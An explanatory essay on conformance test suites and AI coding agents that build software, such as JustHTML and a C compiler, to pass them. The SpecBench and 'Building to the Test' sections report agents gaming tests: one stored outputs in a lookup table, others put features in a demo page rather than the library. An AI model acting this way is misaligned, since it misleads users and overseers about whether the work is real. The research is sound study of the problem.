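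The major JavaScript engine teams seem to read the specification, since V8 could hardly have reproduced two of the specification's errors otherwise. Firefox's developers keep a list, *ECMAScript normative changes*, of small specification changes they need to implement. The Moddable XS team told Park and colleagues that Test262, "as great a resource as it is, is not definitive." Smaller projects may depend on Test262 more. JSHint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for errors, failed 1,406 tests when its maintainer first ran the suite, and Pennisi, in *just call me johnny 262 seed*, treated these failures as work to be done. Apple's 80% threshold gives the makers of a new engine a similar reason to start with the failing tests.

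The evidence on untested clauses is mixed. Rhino's substr bug survived in a case that Test262 did not cover, and JEST found 16 bugs in GraalJS even though GraalJS's developers ran Test262 on every change. However, both engines had implemented the relevant features and got unusual cases wrong. Engines also fail many existing tests, so having a test does not guarantee that engines implement the behavior it checks. Neither COMFORT nor JEST compared error rates in tested and untested parts of the specification, which would be necessary to settle the question.

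Developers seem to notice and report faulty tests. In November 2020, a WebKit developer recorded a failing test as a bug in Test262 and linked to a proposed correction (Suzuki, 2020, *Changeset 269737*). A contributor to Mozilla's bug tracker traced a group of Firefox failures to the suite and reported them. But these examples include only tests that an engine failed. An engine that has copied a test's mistake will pass, so developers have no reason to investigate.

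ECMA-262 leaves some choices to each engine even though existing websites work only if all engines choose the same way. Web Platform Tests' *ECMAScript tests* include cases of this kind. An engine can follow ECMA-262 exactly in these cases and still break websites, so in practice its developers have to match the test as well.

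## Software written from its test suite by AI agents

The major JavaScript engine teams have a detailed specification and seem to read it. Since late 2025, some programmers have openly used an existing conformance suite in place of a specification. They give the suite to an AI coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, and ask for an implementation that passes it. The agent's only other guides are its training and any existing code it can read.

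### HTML parsers built against html5lib-tests

An HTML parser turns the text of a web page into a tree of nested elements. Many pages contain errors, and the HTML5 specification defines exactly how to handle them. In `<b><p></b></i>`, for example, the bold text ends before the paragraph inside it does, and the last tag closes italics that never began. The html5lib-tests suite has about 9,200 tests that work with parsers in any programming language. It grew out of html5lib, a parser written in Python, as Willison explains in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* (2025). Servo's developers used the suite to build html5ever, a fast parser written in Rust.

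Emil Stenström chose to build an HTML parser with agents partly because this suite existed. *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, on the blog Friendly Bit, describes a rough first version that passed under 1% of the tests. The agent, instructed to keep working without asking questions, ran the tests, looked at the failures and changed the code, repeating this until every test passed. But the parser was three times slower than html5lib. Stenström eventually threw the code away and had the agent start again with html5ever's source as a reference, and the new version also went from under 1% to 100%.

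The project took a couple of months of spare time. The agent wrote all of the finished parser, JustHTML, which is roughly 3,000 lines long. Stenström guided the design of its interface, reviewed the code and corrected bad decisions, but admits to still not knowing HTML5 properly. None of the other parsers Stenström tried passed 90% of the suite. The original html5lib passed 88%, and lxml, one of the most popular Python parsers, passed 1%. lxml's popularity suggests that many users do not need most of what the suite tests.

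Willison then had an agent port JustHTML to JavaScript. This took eight prompts and a little over four hours, and would have cost $29.41 at list prices. The agent read the Python code and wrote a plan, which Willison reviewed and amended before telling it to do the rest. The agent counted 8,892 tests passed and 13 skipped because they involve scripts, although Willison gives the total as 9,200. Within days, Anil Madhavapeddy had an OCaml version that passed the same suite, according to Willison (2025), in *AoAH Day 15*. Kyle Howells also had one in Swift within days.

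### What the parser tests missed

The suite does not measure speed. Willison's *swift-justhtml* (2025) reports a benchmark by Howells in which html5ever took 303 milliseconds, the JavaScript port 1,035, the Swift port 1,313 and JustHTML 4,189. Language explains part of the spread, but Swift compiles to machine code and should normally beat JavaScript. In *Porting an HTML5 Parser to Swift* (ikyle.me), Howells describes optimizing the Swift port and finding crashes by fuzzing, or feeding it large amounts of random input.

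Stenström also used the suite to decide which code to delete. After measuring which lines of JustHTML the tests exercised, Stenström reasoned that the tests covered everything important and told the agent to remove the untested code. The code that builds the tree shrank from 786 lines to 453 and ran faster. If any of the deleted code handled something that HTML5 requires but no test checks, the parser lost that behavior. Stenström worried about this and had the agent write a fuzzer, which did crash the parser. After repairs, the parser handled 3 million generated pages without crashing. That is good evidence against common crashes, but a fuzzer that checks only for crashes won't detect when the parser builds the wrong tree.

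The fuzzer also missed at least one way to crash JustHTML, unless that fault appeared later. According to GitLab's security advisories, versions up to 1.9.1 could fail on deeply nested HTML because a function that searched the finished tree had no depth limit. The part of the fuzzer that Stenström published adds between 1 and 20 elements to a page, which is probably too few to trigger this fault.

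The most serious faults were in features outside the suite, such as JustHTML's sanitizer, which removes dangerous code from untrusted HTML, and its converter to Markdown, a simple text format. In versions before 1.15.0, an attacker could get scripts past the sanitizer in some configurations, for instance by disguising them in links. OSV's *CVE-2026-5388* (2026) rates this group of faults 9.3 out of 10, though it notes that most of the faults involving custom settings did not affect the default settings. The project found a further group in its own security review, according to OSV's *GHSA-vrx2-77f2-ww34* (2026). People who write sanitizers by hand make similar mistakes, so these advisories are not evidence that agents write worse code. But users could not judge the sanitizer by JustHTML's perfect pass rate, because the suite did not test it.

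### A C compiler written by a team of agents

Early in 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access. Each one claimed a task by writing a file to a shared repository, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and started another task.

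Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the feedback they gave. Carlini warns that unless the automatic check is nearly perfect, the agent "will solve the wrong problem". The test scripts printed only a few lines, because long output would use up the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. They also had a quick option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter checks before agents could merge their code.

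The finished compiler had 100,000 lines and passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used, including the torture tests of GCC, an established open-source compiler. It could also build the Linux kernel, though on x86 processors it needed GCC for one part of the startup code. Building the kernel had been difficult because it was a single huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. To fix this, Carlini had GCC compile a random majority of the kernel's files and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel failed, the agents could look for the fault among the files their compiler had compiled.

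Users soon found problems outside the tests. The example program in the project's instructions did not compile on new installations of two common Linux systems, because the compiler did not look in the right places for two standard header files. Chris Lattner, who built the widely used compiler Clang, read the source code and concluded in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that it would not generalize well beyond its test suite. Among other signs, he noted that the compiler seemed to hard-code what its tests needed from the system's header files instead of reading those files.

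The compiled programs could also be very slow. *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026) used the compiler to build SQLite, a widely used database. SQLite answered every query correctly, but a benchmark took 2 hours and 6 minutes, 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds it took when GCC compiled SQLite without optimization. One query accounted for about 98% of that time. Without it, the slowdown was roughly tenfold, which is a better guide to ordinary use.

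The compiler also accepted many programs that the C standard requires it to reject, such as ones that declare two things with the same name in the same scope. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) attributes this to the training data, because most published code compiles. The tests may contribute just as much, since a suite of valid programs can't show when a compiler accepts an invalid one. The Shape of Code points to a free collection of tests for the relevant clauses of the standard, which anyone could add to the suite.

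Regehr (2026) provides the best evidence on how closely the compiler was tied to its tests. Regehr's research group had built Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs to test compilers. In an earlier trial, the new compiler silently gave wrong results on 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr ran YARPGen, reduced each failing program to a few lines, and asked another agent, Codex, to fix the bug and add a test for it. After 11 fixes, the compiler gave no wrong results on about 200,000 new programs from each tool.

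When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here the bound is 3/200,000, or 0.0015%, compared with a failure rate of about 14% for Csmith programs before the fixes. The bound applies only to the kinds of programs the tools generate. Regehr thought most of the bugs were mistakes a person might make by writing a C compiler without reading the standard closely. Lattner was largely right about the compiler as Anthropic published it, but its faults on ordinary valid programs were easy to fix once somebody supplied new tests.

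### Why tested and untested behaviour diverge

An agent can run a test suite quickly and without a person's help, so it can try a change, see which tests fail and try again hundreds of times. This steadily brings the tested behaviour closer to what the tests require. Anything the suite doesn't test, including speed, security and error messages, gets no such correction and depends on the model's training, the code it copied and luck. Much of the untested behaviour still turns out right, because a general solution is often an easier way to pass thousands of varied tests than thousands of special cases.

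Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, used this method in February 2026 to rebuild Next.js, a popular web framework. One engineer did it in a week for $1,100 in model usage, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. InfoQ (2026) describes more than 800 AI sessions, in which the model wrote both code and tests. Code that passed went into the product, and code that failed went back to the model with the error messages. Cloudflare's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* reports over 1,700 unit tests and 380 browser tests, some of them ported from the Next.js suite. Cloudflare called the result experimental because it had not yet handled meaningful traffic.

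### The gap on hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much a visible suite overstates the quality of such software. They gave agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel, each with a written specification and a visible suite that mostly tested features one at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features in ways the specification also required. The gap is

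Δ = *s*_visible − *s*_hidden

where each *s* is a pass rate. Nearly all agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their hidden scores differed widely. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size was only a loose predictor (*R*² = 0.21).

| Task | Visible tests | Hidden tests | What the agent built |
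|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 100% | 35% | Separate code for each type of query, which failed when a query combined them |
| C compiler, earlier attempt | 53% | 43% | A genuine compiler of 7,900 lines |
| C compiler, selected attempt | 97% | 0% | A table of 2,900 lines that looked up stored outputs for the visible tests |

The agent had filled the lookup table by running the visible test programs through GCC. The search software then selected the table over the genuine compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call every positive gap "reward hacking", but that label covers both gaming, as with the lookup table, and overfitting, as with the database. Deliberate exploits were rare.

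Some of the gap also arises because combining features is harder than implementing them separately. Adding visible tests reduced the database's gap from 35 points to 9 but increased the C compiler's by 25 points, and made little difference on several other tasks. These results come from models available in early 2026. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so newer ones may do better.

An agent can also pass genuine tests without delivering what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to write a reusable software library that displays tables on web pages. The 222 tests could only check a table on a page, so they ran against a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. The agents could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

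In six runs without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In another 12 runs, the agents had access to the tests, and they used them in 11. All 11 scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them the demonstration page itself handled at least one of four main functions, such as sorting, while the library's version was missing or unused. When Ma and colleagues disabled the unused functions, the tests for them still passed. Instructions not to treat the tests as the goal did not prevent this. The study covers only one task and two agents, so it can't show how common the problem is.

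### Withholding the tests

A test suite that can guide an agent can also help a competitor copy the product. In February 2026 the makers of tldraw, a drawing library that requires a paid licence for commercial use, joked that they would move their tests to a private repository. Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, first reported this as a serious response to Cloudflare's project, then added a correction. In *Open Source in the age of AI*, John O'Nolan, the founder of the publishing platform Ghost, lists private test suites among the ways open-source maintainers resist copying. But O'Nolan says maintainers have done this for a while, so it is only weak evidence that agents have caused them to make their tests private.

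tldraw gave practical reasons for keeping its tests where they were. Moving them would slow development, and the company thought its value lay in making good product decisions, which a copy of the current code does not provide. Lattner similarly expects competitive advantage to shift from code to execution and to the community around a product.

The case for publishing tests is stronger for a conformance suite, because its contributors want rival implementations to agree, as browser makers do with Web Platform Tests. Safety evaluators would benefit if other institutes' harnesses scored replies the same way. They could still withhold some fixtures to detect overfitting, as *SpecBench* does, and publish enough for others to build a harness.

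### An evaluation harness from fixtures

Writing code to score multiple-choice replies is a much smaller job than writing an HTML parser. With a public set of stored prompts, replies and expected marks, an evaluator could probably have an agent write a working harness in an afternoon. The first harness would take more effort than Willison's port, which had a finished parser to copy, but versions in other languages would take little work. Institutes that now share one harness could then build separate ones to check each other's results.

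Shared fixtures can still cause common-mode failures, however. If the fixtures contain a wrong expected mark, every agent will write code that reproduces it.

Missing fixtures are harder to notice. Suppose a share *u* of a model's replies take forms that no fixture covers, and each of two harnesses marks a share *q* of those replies wrongly. If their errors are independent, then

share on which they disagree = 2*q*(1 − *q*)*u*

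share on which both are wrong = *q*²*u*

With *u* at 4% and *q* at 50%, the harnesses disagree on 2% of all replies and are both wrong on 1%. The disagreements would prompt someone to investigate. If the harnesses make exactly the same errors, they never disagree and are both wrong on 2%. Evaluators move closer to this second case when they port one another's code or use the same model to write their harnesses. The HTML parsers already have this problem, since the JavaScript port came from JustHTML, which drew on html5ever.

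Evaluators could look for missing cases with random tests, as Regehr did. A generator could choose an answer first and write a reply around it, so the correct mark would be known in advance. Evaluators should also make sure fixtures run through the same code as live evaluations. Otherwise an agent could write a parser that passes in test mode and leave a different one to score real models, repeating the failure Ma and colleagues found.

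Having an agent write the fixtures as well would be risky. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asked agents to write test suites from the specifications of 165 applications, then ran those suites on copies of each application with one required behaviour broken. Even the best agents' suites caught fewer than 60% of the broken copies, often because they lacked the relevant combination of inputs. When agents wrote applications from the same specifications, those applications passed 82% of the reference tests.

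## MongoDB drivers: one set of test files, a dozen languages

The database company MongoDB was building the same software several times from shared tests long before AI agents made this easy. An application connects to a MongoDB database through a client library, or driver, for the application's programming language. In *The Polyglot's Dilemma*, Davis, Mikola and Yemin (2026) report that the company wrote the whole driver nine times, in C, C#, Go, Java, Node.js, Python, Ruby, Rust and Swift. Its C++ and PHP drivers wrap the C driver, and its Scala and Kotlin drivers wrap the Java one. Wrapping a single C core in every language would have taken less work, but programmers find such libraries harder to install and less natural to use, and the libraries cannot take part in a language's own system for handling several tasks at once. The drawback of writing separate drivers is that MongoDB has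 to keep at least nine code bases consistent.

Written specifications did not keep MongoDB's drivers consistent. *Cat-Herd's Crook* describes a rule for spreading queries across servers. A driver was supposed to choose at random between the nearest server and any others at most 15 milliseconds farther away. Several teams took this to mean any server within 15 milliseconds of the application. If one server is 10 milliseconds away and another is 20, a correct driver uses both, because 20 is less than 10 + 15, but a driver with the misreading uses only the first. One driver had this fault for more than a year before anyone noticed.

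MongoDB next published the rule as a short Python program, but nobody could check that the other drivers matched it. Tests described in English had the same problem. Engineers then rebelled against Cucumber, a tool that runs tests written in English-like sentences, partly because they disliked its syntax. In 2014 they began storing tests in YAML, a plain data format that most programming languages can read. Each driver team writes its own test runner for the shared files, much as each AI evaluator would have to connect its own harness to shared fixtures.

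### A test file from start to finish

MongoDB introduced its current format, the Unified Test Format, in 2020. Davis and colleagues print a complete file, which tests whether a driver repeats an update after losing its connection.

| Part of the file | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Format version 1.4; a server of version 4.4 or later in a replica set (a group of servers that hold the same data) |
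| Set-up | A client, a database, and a collection with one document in which x = 1 |
| Injected fault | The server closes the connection at the next update command |
| Operation | Call updateOne to add 1 to x |
| Expected result | One document matched, one modified, none newly created |
| Expected events | The driver sends exactly two update commands, discards its pool of open connections, and marks the server's state as unknown |
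| Expected final state | One document in which x = 2 |

The runner creates the client under test and a second, internal client. To avoid disturbing the client under test, it uses the internal one to set a fail point, a server feature that can drop a connection, return a chosen error or delay a reply. It then calls updateOne, whose spelling varies by language. The server drops the connection, and the driver should reconnect and send the update again. Every driver is therefore tested against the same failure at the same moment, which would not happen if the test broke connections at random.

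A retry should be invisible to the application, which calls updateOne once and receives one successful result. But if the fault never took effect, the first update would succeed with the same result and final state, and the test would not have exercised a retry. The test rules this out by requiring exactly two update commands. A driver could also retry correctly but keep treating the server as healthy, or keep its other connections to it. This update would still succeed, but later ones might not. The runner detects such mistakes from events the driver reports, including every message it exchanges with the server. MongoDB originally designed this message reporting to let applications monitor their performance.

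The final state matters most when the server carries out a write but the connection fails before the reply arrives. If the driver then sends the increment as a new write, x becomes 3. The file above would not catch this error, because its fail point closes the connection without executing the first update. MongoDB's *Unified Test Format*, the specification for the runners, describes a separate fail point that can commit the write before closing the connection. Test writers have to choose carefully between the two, since a driver that duplicates writes could pass a test that uses the wrong one.

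### From several formats to one

By 2020 MongoDB had separate test formats for reading and writing data, transactions, connection pools and other features. Each format needed its own runner in each driver. The Unified Test Format replaced most of these formats, and scripts converted the old files. The collection grew from 7 files with 1,046 lines to 606 files with 124,168 lines. Much of this growth came from converted tests, so it overstates the number of new checks. Driver teams deleted over 22,000 lines of test code, including 6,038 in the Java driver.

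When engineers change a specification, they change its tests at the same time, along with the test format and runners if necessary. They usually try the change in at least two drivers before publishing it.

### Bug rates before and after the shared tests

MongoDB published its specification for basic reading and writing, known as CRUD, in February 2015. Most drivers adopted its YAML tests almost immediately, but five adopted them late enough that Davis and colleagues could compare bug rates before and after adoption. The researchers used one AI model to classify 6,836 resolved tickets from these five drivers. After a second model and a person reviewed the results, 125 bugs remained in which a driver departed from the CRUD specification.

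| Driver | Such bugs per year before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| C | 8.4 | 1.1 |
| C++ | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| PHP | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Ruby | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Node.js | 1.1 | 2.8 |

The rate fell by 49% to 86% in four drivers and rose by 142% in Node.js. The table shows rounded rates, so percentages calculated from it differ slightly. MongoDB moved these tests to the Unified Test Format during the period, but the new format only made them easier to maintain, so the comparison is evidence about shared tests in general.

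The evidence is fairly weak because the study has no control group, and bug rates tend to fall as software matures, with or without new tests. The counts are also small, at about 12 bugs per driver in each of the "before" and "after" periods if they were spread evenly. Chance alone typically shifts a count of that size by three or four, which could explain much of a 49% fall, but hardly one of 86%. A few misclassified tickets could also change a driver's result. The C++ and PHP drivers wrap the C driver, so three of the four improvements come from partly shared code.

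Tickets also record when somebody found a bug, which may be long after a programmer introduced it. Davis and colleagues found many of the C driver's bugs early, when the teams whose drivers wrap it implemented the specification and its tests. The shared tests therefore probably raised the C driver's "before" rate, which makes the later fall look larger. Even so, they exposed faults that the C driver's own tests had missed.

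The Node.js driver passed the shared tests even though its bulk writes, which send many changes at once, departed from the specification in many ways. *Cat-Herd's Crook* had told developers that a driver that passes the tests meets the specification, but it also acknowledged that engineers sometimes added an expected value to the test files and forgot to make a runner check it. In a ticket about the Node.js driver's retry tests, MongoDB engineers planned to compare results exactly instead of partially, and to make sure that users could read seven fields of a bulk-write result, such as the number of documents deleted.

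The Python driver's runner had a similar gap. When a test expected a bulk write to fail, the runner checked only that it failed and ignored the expected result, according to another MongoDB ticket. If the second of three inserts in a bulk write fails, for example, the driver should report an error and one successful insert. A driver that reported the error and three successful inserts would have passed.

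### Test files for the test runners

MongoDB also has test files for the runners themselves. They come in three groups:

- "Invalid" files break the rules of the format, and an automatic check must reject them.
- "Valid-fail" files follow the rules, but the runner must report a failure when it runs them, for example because the expected result is wrong.
- "Valid-pass" files must run without error.

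The valid-fail files are the most useful check on a runner's comparisons because they catch runners that are too lax. A runner that is too strict fails a correct driver, which prompts somebody to investigate, but when a lax runner passes a faulty driver, nobody has a reason to look. A runner that never reported a failure would pass every valid-pass file and all 606 ordinary ones. Similarly, an AI harness's scorer that marked every reply correct would pass every fixture whose expected mark is "correct".

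Laxness in a runner can be hard to spot because MongoDB's matching rules are deliberately lax in places. The number 1 matches 1.0, and the order of fields does not matter. A returned document may contain extra fields at the top level, so an expected {x: 1} matches {x: 1, y: 1}. Nested documents may not contain extra fields, so {x: {y: 1}} does not match {x: {y: 1, z: 1}}. A runner that allowed extra fields everywhere would still give the right verdict on most files, but a valid-fail file with one extra nested field would reveal the error.

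A runner can also fail a valid-fail file for the wrong reason. If it stops with an error because it doesn't support an operation in the file, it produces the required failure without comparing anything. Pairing the file with a valid-pass file that differs only in the expected value catches this, because a runner that stops early will fail the valid-pass file too.

These files help only if driver teams run them, and not all teams did. An engineer on the Node.js driver asked MongoDB to enable the valid-fail files so that developers could trust the runner's results. According to MongoDB's *Execute valid-fail tests from unified test format spec*, the C driver did not appear to run them either. When MongoDB added a valid-fail file for unsupported operations, the Go, Java, PHP and Ruby teams completed the work. The C, C++ and C# teams left it in their backlogs, and the Swift team decided not to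 do it. Users never see a test runner, so teams can easily put off this work.

The specification for the runners is also open to different readings. MongoDB's *Spec analysis* lists findings from an AI agent's review of it. For example, runners should remember a server's settings after looking them up, but the specification does not define for how long. The agent also found thorough tests of normal operation but few tests of errors in how the runner handles stored objects.

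Developers of JSON Schema, a language for describing what a data file may contain, have moved more of this work into one shared program, Bowtie. (MongoDB uses JSON Schema to check its own test files.) Bowtie runs JSON Schema's official test suite on many implementations and publishes which tests each one fails. An older version of its documentation lists 24 implementations. According to Bowtie's *Adding a New Implementation*, a developer wraps each implementation in a small program that receives test cases from Bowtie and sends back results. Bowtie then does the comparison, so no team's runner can apply a laxer rule, although an error in Bowtie would affect every implementation's results. Developers had already been running the suite privately. According to JSON Schema's *Introducing* post for Bowtie, users could now see the results for many implementations in one place. This arrangement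 suits JSON Schema because a validator mostly checks whether data fits a schema. A MongoDB test involves live connections, injected faults and sequences of events, so the program around each driver would have to do much more.

### Versions, skipped files and optional fields

Each file in the Unified Test Format declares the version of the format it needs. A runner that supports version 1.5 can run files marked 1.0 to 1.5 but not 1.6 or 2.0. The format has had 28 revisions, and the newest runners can still run the oldest files.

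Davis and colleagues regret using a single version number, because it forces teams to add features in a fixed order. Version 1.23 added automatic encryption, 1.26 added a way to wait for connections to open, and 1.27 added checks on tracing, which records how a request passes through a system. A team whose runner supports versions only up to 1.22 can't run the tracing tests until it has handled the earlier additions. If each file listed the features it needs, the team could start with tracing.

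Test authors made the problem worse by marking files with newer schema versions than the files needed. A MongoDB ticket cites a file that was valid under version 1.4 but marked 1.13. Developers then had to implement unrelated features or overstate the version their runner supported. A MongoDB engineer proposed a script that would find the lowest version that works for each file by checking it against successively older schemas until one rejected it.

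Such a script could assign a file too low a version. In MongoDB's *Clarify schema versioning for Unified Test Runner*, an engineer asked for the version to rise whenever the runner's behaviour changes, even if the schema stays the same. Suppose versions 1.7 and 1.8 have identical schemas but 1.8 changes how runners behave. A file that depends on the new behaviour would also pass the 1.7 schema, so the script would mark it 1.7, and an older runner would run it with the old behaviour.

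The specification requires a runner to report an error when a test file is too new for it, but Davis and colleagues describe runners that skip the file. Since 2024, several driver teams have used software that proposes an update to their test files every week and merges it if the driver's tests pass. Skipping lets these updates through before anyone has extended the runner, but it can also hide missing work. If a runner skips 106 of the 606 files and passes the other 500, it has passed everything it ran but only 82.5% of the collection. An error would make the gap obvious, but it would hold up the whole update, including new tests that the runner could already use.

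MongoDB's test files can allow for optional behaviour. For example, some drivers report the identifier of a newly inserted document and others don't. A test author who expects the identifier 2 can mark it with the operator `$$unsetOrMatches`. A driver then passes if it returns 2 or no identifier, and fails if it returns any other value. Without the operator, the author would have to drop the check for every driver or require every driver to return the field.

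### Where unifying stopped paying

MongoDB kept separate test formats for several features, including its binary data format, BSON, and the strings that tell a driver where to connect. Tests for these features check data structures inside the driver, so there is no database operation to call and there are no messages to observe. Tests of how a driver tracks its servers feed simulated replies into the driver's internal logic. Davis and colleagues argue that a format able to express every possible test would have become a full programming language, and MongoDB would have had to maintain an interpreter for it in a dozen other languages.

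Some tests remain in English. MongoDB's *Change Streams* includes several that are hard to express in YAML, so each driver team has to write them by hand. These tests still have the original problem that nobody can easily check whether every team wrote the same thing.

Engineers also write the YAML tests by hand. Davis and colleagues explain that a test's author must know the protocol in detail to state the expected messages, and must understand why the test passes before trusting it. They suggest that a language model could draft more tests and try them on every driver. If all the drivers failed a test, the test would probably be wrong, and if only some did, the test might have exposed a bug. This would be a useful first filter, but it would have wrongly flagged Test262's original test for `o[p] = f()`, which followed the specification but failed in every browser.

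## Ada compilers: independent laboratories with one suite

MongoDB's driver teams run the shared tests on their own work, but the US Defense Department had independent laboratories test Ada compilers. The department had sponsored Ada as a programming language for embedded systems such as weapons, and it wanted every compiler to accept the same language, without subsets or dialects. Contractors could start a project with any compiler, but they had to compile the software they delivered with a validated one. Laboratories in several countries validated compilers with a single suite, and a certificate from any of them was accepted everywhere. AI evaluators who are supposed to reach the same verdict on the same model are in much the same position as those laboratories.

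### The laboratories and their overseers

The Ada Joint Program Office's *Validation Procedures and Guidelines* (1987) set out three levels of authority. The office (AJPO), part of the Defense Department, ran the programme, and its director had the final say in every dispute. Below it, the Ada Validation Organization reviewed the laboratories' reports and kept their practices uniform. The laboratories, called Ada Validation Facilities, did the testing.

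Only a body that represented the US government, or a foreign government with a suitable agreement, could become a facility. At its height the programme had five facilities, two in the United States and one each in Britain, France and Germany. A facility's charter lasted two years. The director could revoke it early for cause and order an outside audit at any time.

All the facilities used the Ada Compiler Validation Capability, or ACVC, a collection of small Ada programs. SofTech, the company that wrote it, started work in September 1979. Version 1.6 had 2,162 tests, of which 800 were mainly illegal programs that a compiler had to reject.

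The suite was large for its time but incomplete, though defence contracts already depended on it. Jacky (1988), in *The DoD Ada validation suite (interesting paper)*, quotes John Goodenough, who helped build the suite. He counted 2,400 programs in version 1.8 and said about 1,400 more were needed to cover the language adequately. By that count, the suite was about 63% complete.

### One validation from start to finish

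A vendor first got the current suite from a facility and ran it in-house. It then booked a test date, signed a contract and paid. As soon as it became a client, it had to list every test it considered faulty or irrelevant to its compiler, with reasons. Its full results had to reach the facility at least 60 days before the visit, along with a signed declaration that the compiler conformed.

The facility spent those two months checking the results and agreeing with the vendor on which tests applied. A test of an optional number type, for instance, doesn't apply to a compiler that lacks the type. The facility then drafted a report listing the expected outcome, and the vendor, the Validation Organization and the AJPO commented on the draft.

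The facility's staff normally visited the vendor only after this. They filled in values specific to the compiler, inserted records that protected the test files from tampering, and ran the same applicable tests the vendor had run. They also ran some of the supposedly inapplicable tests to confirm that they didn't apply. If the results matched the agreed report, the AJPO issued a certificate and made the report public.

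A compiler had to pass every applicable test. Two compilers validated with version 1.6 had these results:

| | Passed | Failed | Inapplicable | Withdrawn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First compiler | 1,865 | 0 | 231 | 66 | 2,162 |
| Second compiler | 1,815 | 0 | 281 | 66 | 2,162 |

Neither compiler failed a test, yet the first passed only 86% of the suite and the second 84%. The Ada rule allowed no failures but excluded tests that did not apply, so deciding which tests applied mattered as much as running them. The facility checked that decision twice for this reason. Apple's threshold for browser engines, by contrast, tolerates failures but counts nearly every subtest.

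A certificate covered one version of a compiler on one configuration. The Ada Joint Program Office's *Ada Validation Certificate* (1997) for a compiler from Irvine Compiler Corporation lists version 8.1.5, a Pentium Pro computer and a particular release of Linux. The German facility, IABG, tested the compiler with version 2.0.1 of the suite.

In 1987, certificates lasted one year. The Irvine certificate lasted only nine months, from 30 June 1997 to 31 March 1998, apparently because the AJPO had by then tied expiry to the version of the suite. Ada Home's *Resources for Ada* gives March 1998 as the end date for certificates under both versions then in use.

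Expiry forced vendors to keep up with the suite, but it could also make the industry appear to have shrunk. The Ada Information Clearinghouse's *List of Ada Compilers for December 1990* (1990) contained 72 tested compilers and nine derived from them. The Clearinghouse warned that the list was much shorter only because it had dropped every compiler validated under version 1.10. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) gave the AJPO a study of the problems caused by annual expiry.

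To allow for ordinary maintenance, the rules let a vendor register a slightly changed compiler without another visit by declaring that it still passed. Any user who doubted this could buy the suite, run it and submit the failures. If the challenge held up, the vendor had 90 days to fix the compiler or lose its validated status. A defence project could also keep using a compiler after its certificate expired, provided that it retested modified versions.

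### Challenging a test

Anyone who thought a test was wrong could send the facility the test's name and a description of the problem, preferably with output that showed it. The facility passed the complaint to the Validation Organization, which consulted a group of Ada experts, and the AJPO then ruled on it. The facility would not start on-site testing of a compiler until the AJPO had ruled on every dispute about that compiler.

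The AJPO withdrew a test if it judged that the test relied on an "incorrect or dubious" reading of the standard. The facility at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, which maintained the suite, then sent the others a new list of withdrawn tests, and all the facilities stopped running the test. Letting doubt be enough to withdraw a test was sensible, because if experts could reasonably disagree about a clause, vendors didn't have to adopt the test author's reading to get a certificate. An ambiguous reply such as "Answer: C. bank" could likewise be removed from the official tests in a suite for AI harnesses.

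Each version of the suite went through six months of public field testing, normally became official on 1 June, and stayed in force for a year. During that year the AJPO could remove tests but not add or correct any, so vendors knew the requirements wouldn't become harder while they prepared. But any gap discovered in the suite during the year stayed open until the next version.

Disputes also tended to make the suite more lenient, because vendors, like the developers of JavaScript engines, had little reason to question tests they passed. The 66 tests withdrawn from version 1.6, about 3% of the total, are therefore weak evidence of how many faulty tests remained.

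The laboratories' verdicts were almost certain to agree, because the laboratories ran the same files, skipped the same withdrawn tests and followed the same central office's rulings. But if that office misread the standard, every laboratory would repeat the mistake. Because the laboratories accepted one another's certificates, vendors also had no reason to have a compiler tested twice. The programme enforced agreement between laboratories but did not routinely measure it, whereas the AI institutes did measure it when they ran the same tests in parallel.

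### What a certificate left out

The AJPO warned buyers that validation covered neither a compiler's performance nor its suitability for a particular job, but some buyers still expected more. McCabe (1996), in *Ada Core Technologies and Ada95 Standards*, an online discussion, complained that validation "didn't appear to prove much". McCabe wrote control software for satellite instruments, where a fault could cost $250 million, and had found a disturbing number of errors in the basic language handling of a validated compiler whose development kit had cost $40,000.

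Robert Dewar, whose company developed the Ada compiler GNAT, replied that validation showed that the vendor had implemented the whole language without major gaps and had implemented the tested parts accurately. No finite suite could show more, because Ada allows programmers to nest loops to any depth, and a compiler might pass a thousand tests with up to 1,000 nested loops but fail with 1,001. Dewar trusted real-world use more but still valued validation, because the suite had found obscure faults in GNAT that thousands of users had missed.

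That answers the charge that validation should have proved a compiler correct, but it is a weaker answer to users who found faults in ordinary code. Cordes, an engineer at Lockheed, did not expect full compliance but had believed that validation was some measure of quality, and reported that validated compilers generated bad code for some of Ada's simpler features. Jacky's post also quotes a user who kept finding differences between validated compilers, checked the manual, and found that one of them had departed from it.

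The design of the tests explains part of this. Randy Brukardt, who has long maintained the suite, wrote that few of its tests combine features, because its main purpose is to show that each feature exists and works. Bugs are much more likely to appear when a program uses features together, as *SpecBench* also found for software written by AI agents. Dan, a compiler maker, recalled in reply that the suite's creators originally meant it to nearly eliminate bugs.

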